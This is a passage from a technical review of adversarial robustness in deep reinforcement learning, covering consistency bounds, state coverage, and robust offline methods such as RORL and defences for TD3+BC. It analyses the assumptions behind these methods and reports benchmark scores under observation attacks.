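$$\max_s\big[V_\pi(s)-\tilde V_\pi(s)\big]\;\le\;\alpha\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big),\qquad \alpha=2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]R_{\max}$$

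Here *V* is the value without an attack, *Ṽ* is the value under the worst attack, and *R*_max is the largest absolute reward for one step. *D*_TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if they have no overlap. The car that steers left with probability 0.525 in the true state and 0.488 on the perturbed reading has a distance of 0.037.

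At γ = 0.99, the printed constant is 19,802 *R*_max. It should be 20,000 *R*_max. Zhang and colleagues treat the attacked agent as a second policy and apply a general bound on the difference in return between two policies, which Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, had proved for another purpose. That bound has two terms, and the copied version leaves out a factor of 1/(1 − γ) in one of them. With the factor restored, the constant becomes

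$$\alpha=2\Big[\frac{1}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]R_{\max}=\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The printed constant is only 1% too small, but that makes the bound false. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step until it slips, and −1 per step forever after. Without an attack it never slips, so its value is 100. An attack that makes it slip with probability 0.00001 per step lowers its value by 0.1998. This is more than the printed bound of 0.1980 but within the corrected bound of 0.2000.

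The size of the constant is a much bigger problem. With rewards between −*R*_max and *R*_max, every return lies between −100 *R*_max and 100 *R*_max, so no attack can reduce the return by more than 200 *R*_max. The bound is below that only if the total variation distance is below 0.01, or 1 − γ in general. It is therefore vacuous if an allowed perturbation in any state can shift more than one percentage point of probability. The car's total variation distance of 0.037 gives a bound of 740 *R*_max, nearly four times the largest possible loss.

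How hard it is to get the total variation distance below 0.01 depends on the algorithm. PPO's penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the total variation distance is at most the square root of half that divergence. This bound guarantees a distance below 0.01 only if the divergence stays below 0.0002 in every state.

DDPG outputs a single action, so the distance between any two different actions is 1, however similar they are. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the actions. The distance between two actions that differ by *d* is then about 0.4*d*/σ. (Their theorem has 0.8 instead of 0.4 because its proof leaves out the factor of one half in the definition of the distance.) In the car example, the adversary can change the steering by 0.15, so getting the distance below 0.01 would require noise with a standard deviation of about 6.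 The steering itself is only 0.10, so that much noise would make the car unsafe.

DQN always takes its top-ranked action, so the distance is 0 if that action stays the same and 1 if it changes. The bound is therefore 0 if no perturbation can change the action in any state, and 100 times the largest possible loss otherwise.

So the theorem gives a reason to prefer consistent policies, but it rarely gives a useful number. The training procedure does not enforce the theorem's condition either, because Zhang and colleagues replace the maximum over all states with a sum over sampled states, which is easier to optimise. An average distance of 0.001 over 10,000 recorded states could mean a distance of 0.001 in each, or that the attacker controls the action completely in ten of them. The sum is the same in both cases, but the maximum over those states, which is what matters for the theorem, is 1,000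 times larger in the second.

A later paper, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024), argues that a robust Q-network must keep its largest Bellman error small, whereas DQN minimises an average. The Bellman error is the gap between the two sides of the recursion for Q-values. The paper's algorithm, CAR-DQN, minimises a practical stand-in for the largest error. This deals with the ten bad states if they are in the data, but it doesn't cover states that were never recorded.

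### Which states an attacked agent reaches

An identity called the performance difference lemma gives the exact cost of an attack, without any maximum. Write ν(*s*) for the observation that the adversary shows in state *s*, and π_ν for the attacked policy, which acts in *s* as π would act in ν(*s*). Define the loss in a single state as

$$\ell(s)=V^\pi(s)-\sum_a \pi\big(a\mid\nu(s)\big)\,Q^\pi(s,a)$$

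This is what one attacked action costs if the attack stops right afterwards. The total cost is the sum of these losses along the attacked agent's path. To see why, compare an agent attacked for ten steps with one attacked for eleven. They reach the same states up to the eleventh action, and only there do they differ, by ℓ in the state that ten attacked steps have led to, discounted by γ¹⁰. Adding up all such differences, from no attack to an endless one, gives

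$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_\nu)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_\nu}}\big[\ell(s)\big]$$

*J* is the expected return from the start, and *d* is the state visitation distribution, here that of the *attacked* policy.

The trainer, however, averages over the recorded states, whose distribution is *D*. The two averages are related if the data cover the attacked agent's states. Suppose that no state is more than *C* times as frequent under attack as it is in the data, so that *d*(*s*) ≤ *C* · *D*(*s*) for every *s*. Then

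$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_\nu)\;\le\;\frac{C}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\big[\max(0,\ell(s))\big]$$

The maximum with zero matters because a perturbation sometimes helps the agent by accident. Without the maximum, recorded states where the perturbation helps could cancel out those where it harms, even though the attacked agent may spend most of its time in the harmful ones.

Suppose the average positive part of the loss is 0.001 per recorded state and γ = 0.99. If the attacked agent visits states as often as they appear in the data, *C* is 1 and the attack lowers the return by at most 0.1. With *C* = 50, the limit is 5. A ratio of 50 can plausibly arise, for example if the attacked agent spends 10% of its time in a group of equally common states that make up 0.2% of the log.

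The car shows how an attack produces such a ratio. Without an attack, it settles on the centre line. If the adversary subtracts 0.1 from both readings at every step, the car stops correcting when its score on the false readings is zero, which happens when 0.5(*x* − 0.1) + (*v* − 0.1) = 0. With no sideways speed, that is at *x* = 0.30, so the car settles 30 centimetres to the right of the centre line and earns 0.91 per step instead of 1. If the drivers who recorded the log never strayed more than 20 centimetres from the centre line, the log contains no states like those where the attacked car spends most of its time.

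In that case *C* is infinite. Ratios of this kind are finite only if the training distribution gives some weight to every state that the other distribution contains (*On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods*, 2022). Spreading the data evenly makes the ratio finite, but the ratio can still be as large as the number of states. If the car's positions and speeds form a grid of 100 × 100 cells, evenly spread data guarantees only *C* ≤ 10,000. With the average loss of 0.001, the limit on the damage is then 1,000, ten times the best return the car can get.

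The same ratio appeared earlier in the theory of policy gradient methods, which improve a policy by following the gradient of its expected return. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) compares several error bounds for learning a good policy. The bound needs no coverage ratio if the learner's largest error over all states is small, but it does need one if only the average error is small, which is usually the case in supervised learning. Methods also differ in whether the data must cover the states visited by every possible policy or only those visited by an optimal policy.

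Robustness requires data that cover more than an optimal policy's states, because an attack is meant to push the agent out of them. The data need not cover the states of every policy, because the adversary can only trigger actions that the network outputs somewhere inside the perturbation box. Agarwal and colleagues also prove that ordinary gradient methods cannot avoid the dependence on coverage, even with exact gradients. Their result is about finding a good policy and does not directly address attacks, but it suggests that the ratio is not just a by-product of a poor proof.

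There is a way around covering the attacked agent's states, and it is hidden in the proof of the consistency bound. The inequality of Achiam and colleagues averages the total variation distance over the states that the *unattacked* policy visits. Zhang and colleagues replaced this average with a maximum in their last step. Without that step, the result is

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_\nu)\;\le\;\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\Big[\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big)\Big]$$

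An attacker who can almost never change the agent's action on the normal path can almost never push the agent off that path, so its behaviour elsewhere hardly matters. The constant already allows for the worst case there. If the average distance on the normal path is 0.0001, the loss is at most 2 *R*_max out of a possible 200 *R*_max.

PPO's samples come from the current policy acting without an attack, so the sum over sampled states is close to the average in this inequality, apart from the discounting. This gives a stronger justification for the on-policy version of the penalty than Zhang and colleagues offer, since they defend the sum only as more practical. The argument is weaker for a replay buffer, whose states come from older versions of the policy, and weaker still for a log of someone else's driving. Both need a coverage ratio again, this time between the unattacked policy's states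 and the recorded ones.

At γ = 0.99, the averaged bound also becomes vacuous once the average change reaches 0.01. The DQN agent that Zhang and colleagues trained with convex relaxation in Bank Heist had certificates for 98.4% of its actions. If an attacker could change the other 1.6%, the bound would allow a loss of 320 *R*_max, more than the maximum possible. Yet their attacks barely lowered the agent's score. Coverage and small average changes guarantee robustness, but an agent can be robust without that guarantee. Networks also generalise to some extent, as the RADIAL agents did on game levels they had never seen.

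Nakanishi and colleagues collect some of their data with perturbed observations, but they still list the mismatch between the states in the buffer and those the current policy visits as an unsolved problem. Imitation learning has a similar problem even without an adversary, because a learner's small errors can take it to states missing from the demonstrations.

### A teacher who chose the route in clear weather

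Coverage concerns where the agent ends up. The labels raise a separate problem, which remains even if the data contain every state.

The methods that use a teacher assume that the action the teacher prefers on a clean observation is still the best one for an agent under attack. Nakanishi and colleagues give a counterexample in which a traveller can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wide one. The narrow bridge is better in clear weather, but the wide one may be better in thick fog.

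Some invented numbers make the trade-off exact. Crossing the narrow bridge pays 10, falling off it costs 10, and the wide bridge pays 8 and is safe even in fog. If fog causes a fall with probability *q*, the narrow bridge is worth

$$10(1-q)-10q=10-20q$$

The wide bridge is better whenever *q* is above 0.1.

The teacher learned in clear weather, so it ranks the narrow bridge first, 10 to 8. At the fork, the student's label is "narrow" on the clean observation and on every perturbed version of it, so making the student more robust there only makes it choose the narrow bridge more reliably. On the bridge, the student learns to steer well despite the fog. Suppose this cuts *q* from 0.3 to 0.15. The narrow bridge is then worth 7 instead of 4, but the student would have earned 8 on the other bridge.

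Single-network methods have the same problem when their Q-values come from clean data. RADIAL even pushes the policy towards the wrong move. When the recorded move is "narrow", its loss penalises a possible switch to the wide bridge, with a weight equal to the difference between the clean Q-values, which is 2.

A consistency penalty does not directly lead the agent to choose the wide bridge, where gentle steering is enough and consistency is easy to achieve. The penalty in a state on the narrow bridge changes what the policy does in that state, but it is not part of the reward, so the critic does not propagate it back to the decision at the fork. Local consistency can therefore make a given route safer, but it provides no comparison between routes.

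An agent that is still collecting data may discover the wide bridge indirectly. A strong penalty can make its steering so sluggish that it sometimes falls off the narrow bridge even in clear weather. Those falls enter the data and lower the narrow bridge's estimated value, so the agent may switch to the wide one. This is an accidental side effect of the penalty, and it can't help a student that learns from a finished teacher's recorded games, because the student's own falls never enter the data.

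Agents have a better chance of withstanding attacks if they take their own randomness into account. DQN's target assumes that the best action follows at every later step, so a few falls during exploration do not change its preference for the narrow bridge. SAC is an off-policy actor-critic method that rewards the policy for staying partly random, and its critic estimates the value of that random policy, including its mistakes. Nakanishi and colleagues cite this as a likely reason why SAC agents are often quite robust without any defence. However, random actions protect an agent only if they resemble what the attacker does. In their experiments, plain SAC in Hopper scored 3,199 without an attack and 2,979 under the worst of eight attacks, but in Walker2d, a two-legged simulated robot, its score fell from 5,866 to 337.

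Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, make the same point with an example of two routes home. Both avoid the rocks when there is no attack, but one passes close to a bomb. Even if training keeps every change of action small, a small change near the bomb is enough to hit it. They raise a related objection to single-step certificates, which do not account for how an attack changes later states. An action that looks safe now can lead to a state from which the next attack does great damage.

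Nakanishi and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They attacked agents trained with a consistency penalty, using both simple attacks and adversaries trained by reinforcement learning. In Walker2d, the PPO agent with the penalty scored 4,323 without an attack, 4,305 under an attack that looks for the largest change in action, and 281 against one of the learned adversaries. In Ant, a SAC agent with the penalty scored 6,790 without an attack, 4,847 under the same simple attack, and 68 under a learned one. The penalty did well elsewhere. In Walker2d, the SAC agent with the penalty scored 5,840 without an attack and 5,180 under the worst attack.

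These figures come from 20 episodes with the median agent of each kind, and the scores under attack vary a lot. They also don't show whether the agents learned a risky way of walking, like the traveller on the narrow bridge, or were still sensitive in ways the simpler attack failed to find. Either way, a policy whose actions barely change under one attack can still lose nearly all its reward under another.

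### When the right action changes within the budget

Sometimes two states need different actions, but the adversary can make them look alike. For example, a post might stand on the centre line of the car's lane, so close to the car that it cannot swerve to the other side. At *x* = 0.05 the car should pass on the right, and at *x* = −0.05 on the left. The reward is 1 for passing on the correct side and −1 for passing on the wrong side.

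With ε = 0.1, the adversary can make either position look like the other. A policy that follows the reading earns 1 without an attack and −1 with one. A policy that always passes on the right is consistent, and if both positions are equally common, it averages 0 with or without attacks. If attacks occur in a share *p* of drives, following the reading earns 1 − 2*p* on average, so the consistent policy is better only if more than half of drives are attacked. With ε = 0.04, the conflict between consistency and reward disappears, because the adversary can no longer produce the same reading from both positions.

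The conflict also appears in the training loss. The perturbed examples label every reading from −0.05 to 0.15 "right" and every reading from −0.15 to 0.05 "left". Readings between −0.05 and 0.05 get both labels, and the network can do no better there than give each a probability of one half. The average worst-case cross-entropy over the two states therefore cannot fall below ln 2, or about 0.69, even with a larger network or more data of the same kind.

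For an agent with discrete actions and continuous states, only a policy that always takes the same action can make the consistency bound exactly zero. If no perturbation of up to 0.1 may change the chosen action at any position, two positions 0.1 apart must lead to the same action. The same is then true of positions 0.2 apart, because both must match the position halfway between them, and this reasoning extends across the whole road.

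Atari games mostly avoid this problem because their states are not continuous in that sense. When the ball in Pong moves, some pixels change by far more than the one brightness level that the adversary controls. The boxes around frames that need different actions do not overlap, so a policy can be fully consistent on real frames without performing worse. This is probably one reason Pong agents can reach a perfect score with a certificate for every action. Robots with continuous sensor readings are a harder case, and the Atari results may be a poor guide to them.

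*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* proves that the best policy under attack is the same as the best ordinary policy under the "consistency assumption of policy", which roughly means that the best action stays the same inside the perturbation box. Robustness then need not reduce clean reward. The result covers value-based agents with discrete actions. The car with the post violates the assumption. The two bridges violate it in a different way, because the fog later on changes which route is best even if the readings at the fork are unambiguous. For the theorem to cover them, the best action would have to stay the same under perturbations all along the route.

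Zhang and colleagues give an extreme case, a three-state toy environment in which the adversary can show any state as any other. The agent earns 1 by moving on from state 1 or by staying in state 2 or 3. Any policy that picks different fixed actions in different states earns nothing under attack, because the adversary can always trigger the wrong one. Always staying earns 100 from states 2 and 3 but 0 from state 1, always moving earns about 33 from each state, and choosing at random earns 50 from each state. No policy is best in all three states, so a designer has to decide which starting states matter most.

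No loss function can fix this for a policy that sees only the current observation, because that observation lacks the necessary information. A policy with memory might do better. A car that was at *x* = 0.05 a moment ago cannot suddenly be at −0.05, so a reading of −0.05 is suspect. Zhang and colleagues mention history-dependent policies as future work.

### What Q-learning needs from exploration

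Some methods take their labels from a Q-network that is still learning, so the quality of the labels depends on the data it has trained on. Fischer and colleagues rely on random exploration to bring their Q-network to the correct values. But the student policy selects the actions, so it also determines which states the Q-network learns about. Although Q-learning can correct for an unusual choice of actions, it can't correct for states that never appear in the replay buffer.

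Random exploration is a poor substitute for an attacker here. Suppose an agent with four actions makes a random move 1% of the time. The probability that it picks one particular unfavoured action is 0.0025, and the probability that it does so three times in a row is 1.6 × 10⁻⁸. In 4 million frames, the length of Fischer and colleagues' training runs, this would happen 0.06 times on average, even if the sequence could start in any frame. An attacker who controls the observations may be able to cause it at will. The student in those experiments explored through noise in its network weights, so the exact numbers don't apply to it, but exploratory mistakes usually don't follow the deliberate sequences that an attacker induces.

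If three wrong moves lead to a new state, *Q*'s ranking of actions there is an untested extrapolation, and the student learns to follow it under perturbation as if it were correct. The problem may be worse for a student that has become insensitive to its input, since it probably responds to fewer differences between states and so visits fewer of them. The labels also change during training, because the action *Q* ranks highest in a state can change as its estimates improve. Fischer and colleagues assume that the student can keep up with these changes.

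More exploration does not solve the problem of the two bridges. Perfect exploration in clear weather gives *Q* values of exactly 10 for the narrow bridge and exactly 8 for the wide one. The label at the fork is then wrong for an agent in fog, even though *Q* has no uncertainty about it.

The assumptions fail in different ways, and most failures can be seen only by running the trained agent under attack or logging the states it reaches during the attack.

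| Assumption | Methods that need it | Sign of its failure |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour changes little in all states that matter, not only on average in the data | Consistency penalties for PPO, DDPG and DQN | The average penalty is low, but a few recorded states have very large changes of action |
| The data cover the states that the attacked agent reaches, or the attack almost never changes an action on the normal path | All methods that train on stored states, especially distillation from a finished teacher's games | The attacked agent reaches states that are rare or absent in the log, and its penalty is much higher there |
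| The best action in clear conditions is still best under attack | Robust Student-DQN, distillation from an ordinary teacher, and penalties or overlap losses that use clean Q-values | Single actions hold up, but the score collapses under a learned adversary, or a more cautious route scores higher |
| The best action stays the same inside the perturbation box | Consistency penalties, training on perturbed inputs with clean labels, and the theory behind CAR-DQN | The worst-case loss stops falling, and the clean score drops as the budget grows |
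| Exploration reaches the relevant states and tries the relevant actions there | Robust Student-DQN, and the DQN versions of the consistency penalty and RADIAL | In rarely visited states, actual returns differ widely from the Q-values |

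## Can a policy be made robust from a fixed dataset?

An agent that collects its own data can discover its critic's mistakes by acting on them. Suppose three ways of steering the car are each worth 5, but the critic rates them 4, 5 and 7. The actor learns to pick the one rated 7, the car tries it and gets about 5, and the next update lowers the estimate. In offline reinforcement learning, the car never tries it, so the estimate stays too high, and the recursion for Q-values raises the estimates for earlier states too.

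Offline algorithms discourage actions missing from the data. TD3+BC adds a behaviour-cloning term to the actor's loss, which keeps the policy near the recorded actions, and BCQ restricts the policy in a similar way. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) instead lowers the critic's value estimates for unrecorded actions.

Offline training already has the problem of unfamiliar actions. An attack on observations adds unfamiliar states, and a consistency penalty can make the critic's estimates for those states worse. Suppose the drivers in the log never strayed more than 20 centimetres from the centre line, and a ditch begins at 25. With ε = 0.1, a penalty on the critic makes its estimate at *x* = 0.28 resemble its estimate at *x* = 0.20. The log has no data from the ditch, so the critic's estimate for the ditch is about as high as its estimate for the lane.

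### Three extra losses

Yang, Bai and colleagues (2022) designed an offline method, RORL, around this problem. They first showed that caution about actions does not make a policy robust. When they trained CQL on recorded Walker2d trajectories, even tiny perturbations to its observations lowered its score a lot, and the critic's estimates changed sharply between neighbouring states.

RORL builds on SAC-10, a version of the actor-critic method SAC with ten critics. Each critic learns from the target

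$$y=r+\gamma\Big[\min_{j}Q_j(s',a')-\alpha\log\pi(a'\mid s')\Big]$$

Taking the lowest of ten ratings keeps one inflated estimate from doing much harm. The last term is SAC's usual reward for randomness. RORL adds three losses, two for the critics and one for the policy.

The smoothing loss compares a critic's estimate at a recorded state with its estimate at a perturbed one, for the recorded action *a*. With δ = *Q*(*ŝ*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*), it is

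$$L_{\text{smooth}}=\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\Big[(1-\tau)\,\max(\delta,0)^2+\tau\,\min(\delta,0)^2\Big],\qquad \tau=0.2$$

Suppose the critic gives 10 at the recorded state.

- At one perturbed state it gives 12, so δ = 2 and the loss is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2.
- At another it gives 8, so δ = −2 and the loss is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8.

The loss penalizes an overestimate four times as heavily as an equally large underestimate. The trainer keeps only the worst perturbed state, so an underestimate must be twice as large as an overestimate to be corrected first. Overestimates are penalized more because an actor favors actions with overestimated values and avoids those with underestimated ones, so only overestimates are dangerous offline.

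In Walker2d tests without an attack, τ = 0 did poorly, and τ = 0.5, which treats both errors alike, did worse than no smoothing. With τ = 0, the critic can remove an overestimate at the perturbed state by raising its estimate at the recorded state, which probably explains why Yang and colleagues found that a very small τ inflates the values of recorded actions.

Smoothing ties the perturbed state to its recorded neighbour but does not make the estimate there cautious. The second critic loss does this. It samples a perturbed state *ŝ*, lets the current policy choose an action *â* there, and lowers each critic's estimate by an amount that depends on how much the ten critics disagree:

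$$L_{\text{ood}}=\big(y_{\text{ood}}-Q_i(\hat s,\hat a)\big)^2,\qquad y_{\text{ood}}=Q_i(\hat s,\hat a)-\lambda\,u(\hat s,\hat a)$$

Here *u* is the standard deviation of the ten estimates, and the trainer treats the target *y*_ood as a constant. The critics start from different random weights, so they tend to agree where data are plentiful and differ where data are scarce. If five critics give 9 and five give 11, *u* is 1. If five give 5 and five give 15, *u* is 5, and with λ = 1 every critic's target is 5 below its current estimate. In the ditch example, this loss should lower the estimates where the drivers never went.

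The target falls with the estimate, so the loss keeps lowering values as long as the critics disagree. If λ stayed at its initial value, the loss could turn all the values negative, so the trainer reduces λ during training, for example from 1 to 0.1 on Walker2d.

The third loss is a consistency penalty on the policy, of the kind that Zhang and colleagues and Shen and colleagues used online:

$$\beta_P\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_J\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big)$$

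*D_J* is the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences in the two directions. Only this loss acts directly on the network that the agent uses after training.

To find *ŝ*, the trainer draws 10 or 20 random points in the box and keeps the worst. A gradient-based version took 73 seconds per thousand updates instead of 30 but produced about equally robust agents.

### What the theorem assumes

Yang and colleagues support the method with a theorem about linear problems, in which rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features φ(*s*, *a*). The critic is then a linear regression, and the uncertainty of its estimate is proportional to

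$$\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}\phi(s,a)},\qquad \Lambda=\sum_i\phi(s_i,a_i)\,\phi(s_i,a_i)^{\top}$$

Λ measures how much data there is in each direction of the feature space. If the features are the car's position and speed, and every record has a speed of zero, Λ is zero in the speed direction. It then has no inverse, and the data give no information about the effect of speed.

PBRL, an earlier offline method with an ensemble penalty, assumes that its sampled actions fill all such gaps. Yang and colleagues consider this unachievable in practice. Smoothing adds another term to Λ:

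$$\sum_i\frac{1}{|B(s_i)|}\sum_{\hat s\in B(s_i)}\big[\phi(\hat s,a_i)-\phi(s_i,a_i)\big]\big[\phi(\hat s,a_i)-\phi(s_i,a_i)\big]^{\top}$$

If these differences span the whole feature space for at least one recorded state, the new term is positive in every direction and Λ has an inverse. In the simplest case, where the features are the state itself, the term is about *m*ε²/3 in each direction for *m* records, or about 33 for a million records with ε = 0.01.

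The larger Λ reduces the uncertainty and so gives a tighter bound than PBRL's on how far the learned policy falls short of the best one. But the extra 33 reflects an assumption, repeated for every record, that speed has no effect, rather than evidence about its effect. That assumption is false for the car. The proof also requires the true one-step values at *s* and *ŝ* to be nearly equal, and the justification given is that training makes the learned value function smooth. Finally, the proof assumes that the targets at the perturbed states are correct, although nobody has observed those values.

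The spanning condition is also hard to meet. If the features include the action, changing only the state can't move them in that direction. The last layer of RORL's critics has 256 features, while Hopper has 11 sensor readings, so small perturbations move the features in roughly 11 directions. Yang and colleagues argue that a network's nonlinearity supplies enough variation. It may supply some in every direction, but probably very little in most of them. The theorem also concerns performance without an attack, so it doesn't establish robustness to one.

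### Scores with and without an attack

The standard test for offline algorithms is D4RL, a collection of fixed datasets recorded from simulated robots. Its scores run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert one. The "medium" datasets come from a half-trained policy, the "medium-replay" datasets come from the training run that produced such a policy, and the "medium-expert" datasets mix medium and expert data.

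Without an attack, RORL averaged 85.7 over 15 datasets. EDAC, the previous best method, averaged 82.9 with 10 to 50 critics and 71.2 when Yang and colleagues limited it to ten. PBRL averaged 74.4, CQL 70.2 and plain behaviour cloning 49.7. Smoothing therefore did not reduce clean performance here, and it may have helped the critic generalise.

These clean scores come from different agents than the ones that faced the attacks. Yang and colleagues trained agents with budgets of at most 0.01 for the clean benchmark and new agents with budgets of up to 0.07 for the attack experiments. They also chose several settings separately for each dataset, presumably by running the agents in the simulator, which someone with only a log can't do.

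In the attack experiments, Yang and colleagues scaled every sensor reading to a standard deviation of 1, so a budget of 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation. They averaged scores over budgets from 0 to 0.3, where 0.3 is more than four times the largest training budget. The action-difference and critic attacks each had a weak version, which kept the worst of 50 random points, and a strong version, which took ten gradient steps from each of 20 starting points.

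| Attack on agents trained on "medium" data | HalfCheetah: RORL / EDAC | Walker2d: RORL / EDAC | Hopper: RORL / EDAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 58.6 / 59.2 | 94.1 / 95.1 | 84.8 / 72.2 |
| Action difference, random search | 49.5 / 44.5 | 91.0 / 68.3 | 78.4 / 69.7 |
| Action difference, gradient search | 38.0 / 33.0 | 56.9 / 37.2 | 53.9 / 45.5 |
| Critic, random search | 43.5 / 38.1 | 71.0 / 62.1 | 51.5 / 38.3 |
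| Critic, gradient search | 28.2 / 25.0 | 43.3 / 35.9 | 34.7 / 23.7 |

RORL did better in every row except random noise on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. The gains are moderate, and the type of search matters more than the algorithm. On Walker2d, gradient steps lowered RORL's score from 91.0 to 56.9 under the same objective. Random search is weak when there are many inputs. If an output depends equally on 17 readings, the best of 50 random points typically shifts it about a third as much as the worst corner of the box would.

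An average over the perturbation budget ε doesn't show at which budgets the agent fails, so Yang and colleagues also report averages weighted by budget. For RORL on Walker2d, weighting lowers the average under the random search for action differences only from 91.0 to 89.1, so the agent performs well across the whole range. Under the strongest critic attack, the average drops from 43.3 to 26.7. If the score fell linearly from 93 to zero at ε = 0.3, the two averages would be higher, at 46.5 and 31, so RORL probably kept little of its score at the largest budgets.

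The critic attacks used each agent's own critic, and a jagged critic guides attacks poorly. Yang and colleagues therefore also attacked each agent using the other's critic. The results showed that the own-critic attacks had made EDAC look more robust than it was. When the same critic guided the attacks on both agents, RORL's lead over EDAC on Walker2d grew from 37.3 points to 51.2 at the largest budget of the random-search attack.

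### Which loss does the work

Yang and colleagues removed the losses one at a time on Walker2d.

| Version | Random noise | Action difference, random search | Critic, gradient search | Average over five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RORL | 94.1 | 90.9 | 43.3 | 71.2 |
| No disagreement penalty | 68.4 | 62.0 | 22.0 | 45.2 |
| Disagreement penalty at recorded states only | 74.1 | 70.5 | 26.9 | 52.4 |
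| No policy smoothing | 92.8 | 78.7 | 39.3 | 65.3 |
| No critic smoothing | 92.7 | 91.1 | 40.2 | 68.7 |

They conclude that the disagreement penalty is the most important part. It raises the average score by 26 points, about 19 of which come from applying it at perturbed states as well as recorded ones. Most of the gain comes from the agent walking better in general rather than resisting attacks, since removing the penalty lowers the score by about 26 points even under random noise, which hardly affects these agents.

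Removing policy smoothing, by contrast, lowers the score by 1.3 points under random noise and 12.2 under the action-difference attack, so it is the part that specifically adds robustness. Critic smoothing makes the least difference, perhaps partly because its weight is only 0.0001.

Smoothing alone helped little in offline training, whereas a consistency penalty was often enough by itself in the online methods. Adding both kinds of smoothing to EDAC, but not the disagreement penalty, helped slightly at large attack budgets but lowered its overall score under attack. Adding them to IQL, an offline method without an ensemble, helped slightly on Walker2d and Hopper and hardly at all on HalfCheetah. RORL uses no disagreement penalty on HalfCheetah, where ten critics already give cautious enough value estimates, so there it is SAC-10 with smoothing. It averaged 43.6 over the five attacks, compared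 with 41.1 for SAC-10.

### The same penalties without an ensemble

If most of RORL's advantage comes from its ensemble, simpler offline algorithms should gain less from smoothing. Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2024) provide a test in *Towards Robust Policy*, where they attacked BCQ, CQL and TD3+BC and then added two defences to TD3+BC. The critic defence penalises (*Q*(*ŝ*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*))², and the actor defence penalises (π(*ŝ*) − π(*s*))². During training, five PGD steps with a budget of 0.05 produce the perturbed state *ŝ*. Neither defence penalises uncertainty.

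They used four attacks: random noise, the action-difference attack, the critic attack with the agent's own critic, and a critic attack in which the attacker learns a new critic first. This last attack, which resembles the one that did the most damage to Zhang and colleagues' Hopper agent, is useful offline because the agent's own critic may be badly wrong about the states that the agent actually reaches. The attacker watches the agent for at most 10,000 steps in the test environment, the equivalent of ten full-length episodes, and fits a critic *Q_R* to what it sees:

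$$L_R=\mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma Q_R(s',a')-Q_R(s,a)\big]^2+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\hat a\in B(a)}\big(Q_R(s,\hat a)-Q_R(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

The first term fits the agent's real returns, and the second keeps the critic smooth in the action.

On Walker2d, the difference between the two critic attacks was largest for CQL. Its score fell from 55.8 to 36.7 when the attacker used CQL's own critic and to 13.8 with the fitted critic. CQL is designed to distort its critic's ratings of unrecorded actions, which may explain why that critic is a poor guide for the attacker. BCQ fell from 49.8 to about 17 under either attack. TD3+BC fell from 73.5 to 43.7 with its own critic and to 48.2 with the fitted critic, so the more elaborate fitted-critic attack is not always stronger. Nguyen and colleagues rank it as the most harmful overall, followed by the ordinary critic attack, the action-difference attack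 and random noise. They summarize results with the interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the runs.

The paper reports that the actor defence raised the average score under attack from 0.53 to 0.57, where 1 is expert level, and the critic defence raised it to 0.55. It describes these as gains of 11% and 10%, but the printed scores correspond to about 8% and 4%. The undefended agent scores 0.87 without an attack, so by either set of figures, most of the loss caused by the attack remains.

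The full tables give a clearer picture. These are plain averages over three robots and three datasets (expert, medium-expert and medium-replay):

| Attack | TD3+BC | With critic defence | With actor defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 77.0 | 76.2 |
| Random noise | 69.5 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Action difference | 58.3 | 57.4 | 63.0 |
| Agent's own critic | 40.2 | 44.7 | 46.7 |
| Critic fitted to test episodes | 43.8 | 44.8 | 43.5 |

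The actor defence helps against the two attacks that use the agent's own networks, but neither defence helps noticeably against the attack that uses the fitted critic. Part of the apparent robustness may therefore come from giving the first two attacks poorer directions for their perturbations.

The averages also combine very different cases. On Walker2d with medium-expert data, the critic defence raised the score under the fitted-critic attack from 45 to 70. With expert data, it lowered the score from 89 to 64. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the critic defence needs data that are both varied and good, since expert data cover too narrow a range and medium-replay data contain low returns. That would fit the coverage condition, but the evidence is weak. In the medium-expert case, the undefended agents' scores had a standard deviation of 35 points across seeds even without an attack, and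 the critic defence raised the clean score by 16 points, so some of the 25-point gain under attack probably comes from fewer failed training runs.

### Restoring the state instead of changing the policy

*DMBP* (Yang and Xu, 2024) corrects the policy's input instead of changing the policy. A predictor estimates the true state from the recent past, and an ordinary offline policy acts on that estimate. The predictor supplies the memory that a policy acting on a single observation lacks, so a sudden jump in the car's reported position need not lead to a wrong action.

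The predictor is a diffusion model, a type of network best known for generating images. Training takes a recorded state *s*, adds Gaussian noise *z* of a known size, and teaches the network to predict the noise:

$$\tilde s=\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,s+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\;z,\qquad \hat s_{\text{est}}=\frac{\tilde s-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\;z_\theta}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha}}$$

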